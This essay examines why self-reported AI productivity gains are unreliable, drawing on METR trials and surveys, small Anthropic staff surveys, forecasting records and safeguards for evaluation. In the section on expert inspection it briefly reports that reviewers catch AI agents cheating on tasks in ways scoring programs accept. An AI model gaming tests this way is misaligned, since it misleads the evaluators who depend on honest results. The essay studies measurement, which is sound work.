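People who estimate how much time an agent saves them may not count the time it takes from their colleagues. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a company survey in which technical staff who used coding agents said the agents saved them a median of nine hours a week. In answer to a separate question, 55% said they had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. The first question covered only the respondent's own tools, so the nine hours don't account for time lost to colleagues'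 use of AI.

Self-selection affects surveys and trials in opposite directions. In its survey of 349 technical workers, METR got responses from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and enthusiasts may well have been more willing to spend time on a long questionnaire about AI. In the second trial, enthusiasts stayed away. A survey can therefore produce a high figure and a trial a low one even when both draw participants from the same profession.

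Skill with the tools could explain part of the disagreement between users, but the evidence is thin. Only 44% of the developers in the first trial had used Cursor before. Domenic, a participant, says his employer, Google, barred him from most leading AI coding tools, so he had practised only on weekend projects. Yet METR found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience worked about 25% faster with AI. A second developer then told METR that he had misreported his experience and had also passed 50 hours. Including his tasks reduced the group's gain to roughly zero.

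Among METR's staff, the person with the highest time-savings factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running several agents at once could be a skill that the first trial missed, since it assigned tasks one at a time. It could also be a way to get through a lot of less important work.

Direct evidence that financial interest affects these impressions is even weaker. People at start-ups reported larger gains in METR's survey, and employees who own shares in an AI company have a reason to believe in its product. But start-up staff also do different work and may use AI more. The developers in the first trial had no such stake and were still wrong by about 40 percentage points, so financial interest isn't needed to explain an error of that size.

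### Sixteen colleagues are not sixteen independent opinions

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic or too sceptical, or their work may suit AI less well. METR leans weakly towards the view that they were more realistic. The staff also share an office, a chat channel and a set of well-known results, so their opinions are likely to be similar.

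This matters for the small staff surveys behind Anthropic's safety decisions. In February 2026, after follow-up questions, none of 16 respondents thought that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The formula for an agent that fails every run also gives the largest share p of all comparable staff who could still say yes, at one-sided 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%

This limit holds only if the 16 are an independent random sample. Suppose instead that colleagues' answers have a correlation of 0.2 with one another. A standard approximation for the number of independent answers they are worth is

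16 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 4

and with four independent answers the limit rises to about 53%. The correlation is invented, but it is not high for people who discuss the same model every day. The five respondents who changed their answers after Anthropic questioned them make independence even less plausible.

Both percentages also describe what people would say, so if the whole staff shares a mistaken belief about the model, surveying more people only measures that belief more precisely.

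### Why fast tasks don't make a fast project

A person can be right about a large speed-up on particular tasks and still overestimate the speed-up of their work as a whole. A ten-week project might involve four weeks of programming, three weeks of waiting for experiments, and three weeks of review and decisions. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Even if programming took no time, the speed-up would be only about 1.7 times. If programming is ten times as fast but the extra code makes review and decisions take 50% longer, the project takes 7.9 weeks, a speed-up of less than 1.3 times.

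Something like the last case seems to be happening in many companies. *Vibe Coding* cites records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, faults per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output.

People also change what they do when some tasks take less time. In May, METR (2026) distinguished three meanings of a speed-up, depending on which tasks are compared. For example, a person spends four hours programming and four hours writing documents. AI then makes the programming four times as fast but doesn't affect the writing, and the person still spends four hours on each.

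| What is compared | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the tasks the person did before AI | (4 + 4) / (4 + 1) | 1.6 times |
| Value of a day's work | √(4 × 16) / √(4 × 4) | 2 times |
| Time for the tasks the person does now | (4 + 16) / (4 + 4) | 2.5 times |

The middle row uses a formula from METR's example, in which value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of programs, so a day that produces many of one and few of the other isn't worth much. METR shows that the value gain lies between the other two gains if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time sensibly. The developers in the 2025 trial didn't know how much AI helped, so in practice the value gain can fall outside that range.

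People asked how much faster AI makes them will most naturally think of their current work, which gives the highest of the three figures. This may be why the median respondent in METR's survey reported a threefold gain in speed but at most a doubling in value.

The gap is widest for work that people do only because AI has made it easy, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". In an internal Anthropic survey, 27% of the work done with Claude would not have happened otherwise. METR examined eight pieces of work by one of its staff and found that Cadillac tasks made up about 47% of the estimated human time. If these tasks were worth nothing, a tenfold time saving for that person would be only a 5.3-fold gain in value. They usually have some value, though. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* described using agents for experiments and for jobs they had been putting off, some of which may turn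 out to be important.

The same reasoning applies to counts of code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, which Kwa took as a sign that researchers' output had more than doubled. In the discussion of Kwa's post, one reader considered the case where work other than coding takes half the working time and strictly limits how much coding is useful. Useful code could then at most double. An eightfold increase must mean either that researchers can get more done without a matching increase in the other work, or that much of the extra code adds little, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

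Staff at Anthropic who said their best model made them about 12 times as productive were probably describing only the tasks they give it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

### Forecasts that were too low

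The economists and machine-learning experts who predicted the results of the 2025 trial were far too optimistic about AI. Forecasts of the pace of AI progress, however, have recently been too low.

In late 2025, when METR's latest result was a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, the forum commenter Nikola informally polled METR staff. The 12 respondents gave an average probability of 68% that the longest 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026. Ten people answered a second question and put the chance of passing 32 hours at 29%. The answers implied a median of a little over 20 hours. Doubling every seven months would have given about 10 hours by the end of 2026, and doubling every four months about 26, so the staff expected growth close to the faster trend.

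METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May, after only about six months. The staff were right to expect more than the slower trend and, if anything, were underconfident. Squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, a common way to score forecasts, gives (1 − 0.68)² ≈ 0.10, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But one question isn't enough to show that a group forecasts well, and the 32-hour question is hard to judge from the task suite METR used at the time.

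Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research were also too low, if METR's November estimate for Anthropic is right. METR estimated a factor of about two, with a range of 1.3 to 3, which surprised its own team. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. This comparison is less decisive than the one in the developer trial, because METR's figure is partly a judgement and the two ranges meet at 1.3.

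Experts overestimated how much the tools of early 2025 would help skilled people with familiar code, and some then underestimated how quickly the models were improving. These errors run in opposite directions, so they don't show a general bias for or against AI. Lowering every expert estimate by 40 points would have made the underestimates worse.

### What experts notice that tests miss

Experts judge work much more reliably when they can inspect it. METR's reviewers catch cheating that a scoring program accepts, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed a benchmark's tests. The developers in the 2025 trial reported similar faults in AI-written code. All of them said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

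Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution in these projects, but typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A test of basic function would miss these faults.

Users can judge some of their own limitations too. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who programmed with an agent understood their code less well than those who used a chatbot, and that they generally knew it. Across both groups, people's ratings of their own understanding correlated with their test scores. They could draw on direct experience of the code, whereas the developers in METR's trial had to imagine how the same work would have gone without AI.

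An evaluator can therefore trust an expert's judgement that a patch is badly written, or that one task suits AI better than another, more than the same expert's estimate of a threefold speed-up.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Random assignment has the strongest record, because it revealed an error that the developers, the economists and the machine-learning experts all shared. It works only while people accept the assignment. METR has considered shorter and more intensive trials, higher pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning by developer would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer might join if they risked losing AI completely.

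Screen recordings confirmed the developers' reported times and showed that, in three of the 54 tasks METR checked, someone had used AI when they weren't supposed to.

Writing forecasts down in advance revealed the experts' error but didn't reduce it, and paying for accuracy didn't prevent it. METR offered most of the outside experts up to $50, with a deduction based on the square of their error. Someone who predicted that tasks would take 39% less time would still have received about $18. A larger penalty might have made the experts think harder. The effect of the incentive is unknown because no group made the same forecast without pay.

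Examining people's actual work is a promising way to check extreme claims. Seven people in METR's survey gave at least two answers that put their gain in value at ten times or more. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. One of the other five seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. Seven cases are very few, and METR's reviewers had their own expectations, but the check takes only hours and any company survey could include it.

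Better wording probably helps as well. Respondents gave lower answers when asked about value than when asked about speed, as METR had predicted, though nobody knows the true figure for them. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* points out a simpler flaw in many questionnaires. If people can only agree or disagree that AI makes them more productive, those it has slowed down give the same answer as those it hasn't affected.

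Checking answers against each other is weaker protection, since it misses anyone who exaggerates consistently. METR removed only 3% of responses this way. METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the users themselves. This is reasonable, since managers and researchers see more of the whole project, but METR hasn't yet shown that their estimates are more accurate. As a stricter test of what people say they would give up to keep their AI tools, METR has proposed taking the tools away from some of them for a month.

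Companies can't wait for all of this before surveying their staff. As Redwood Research argues, careful surveys are among the best sources of information available on models that only employees can use.
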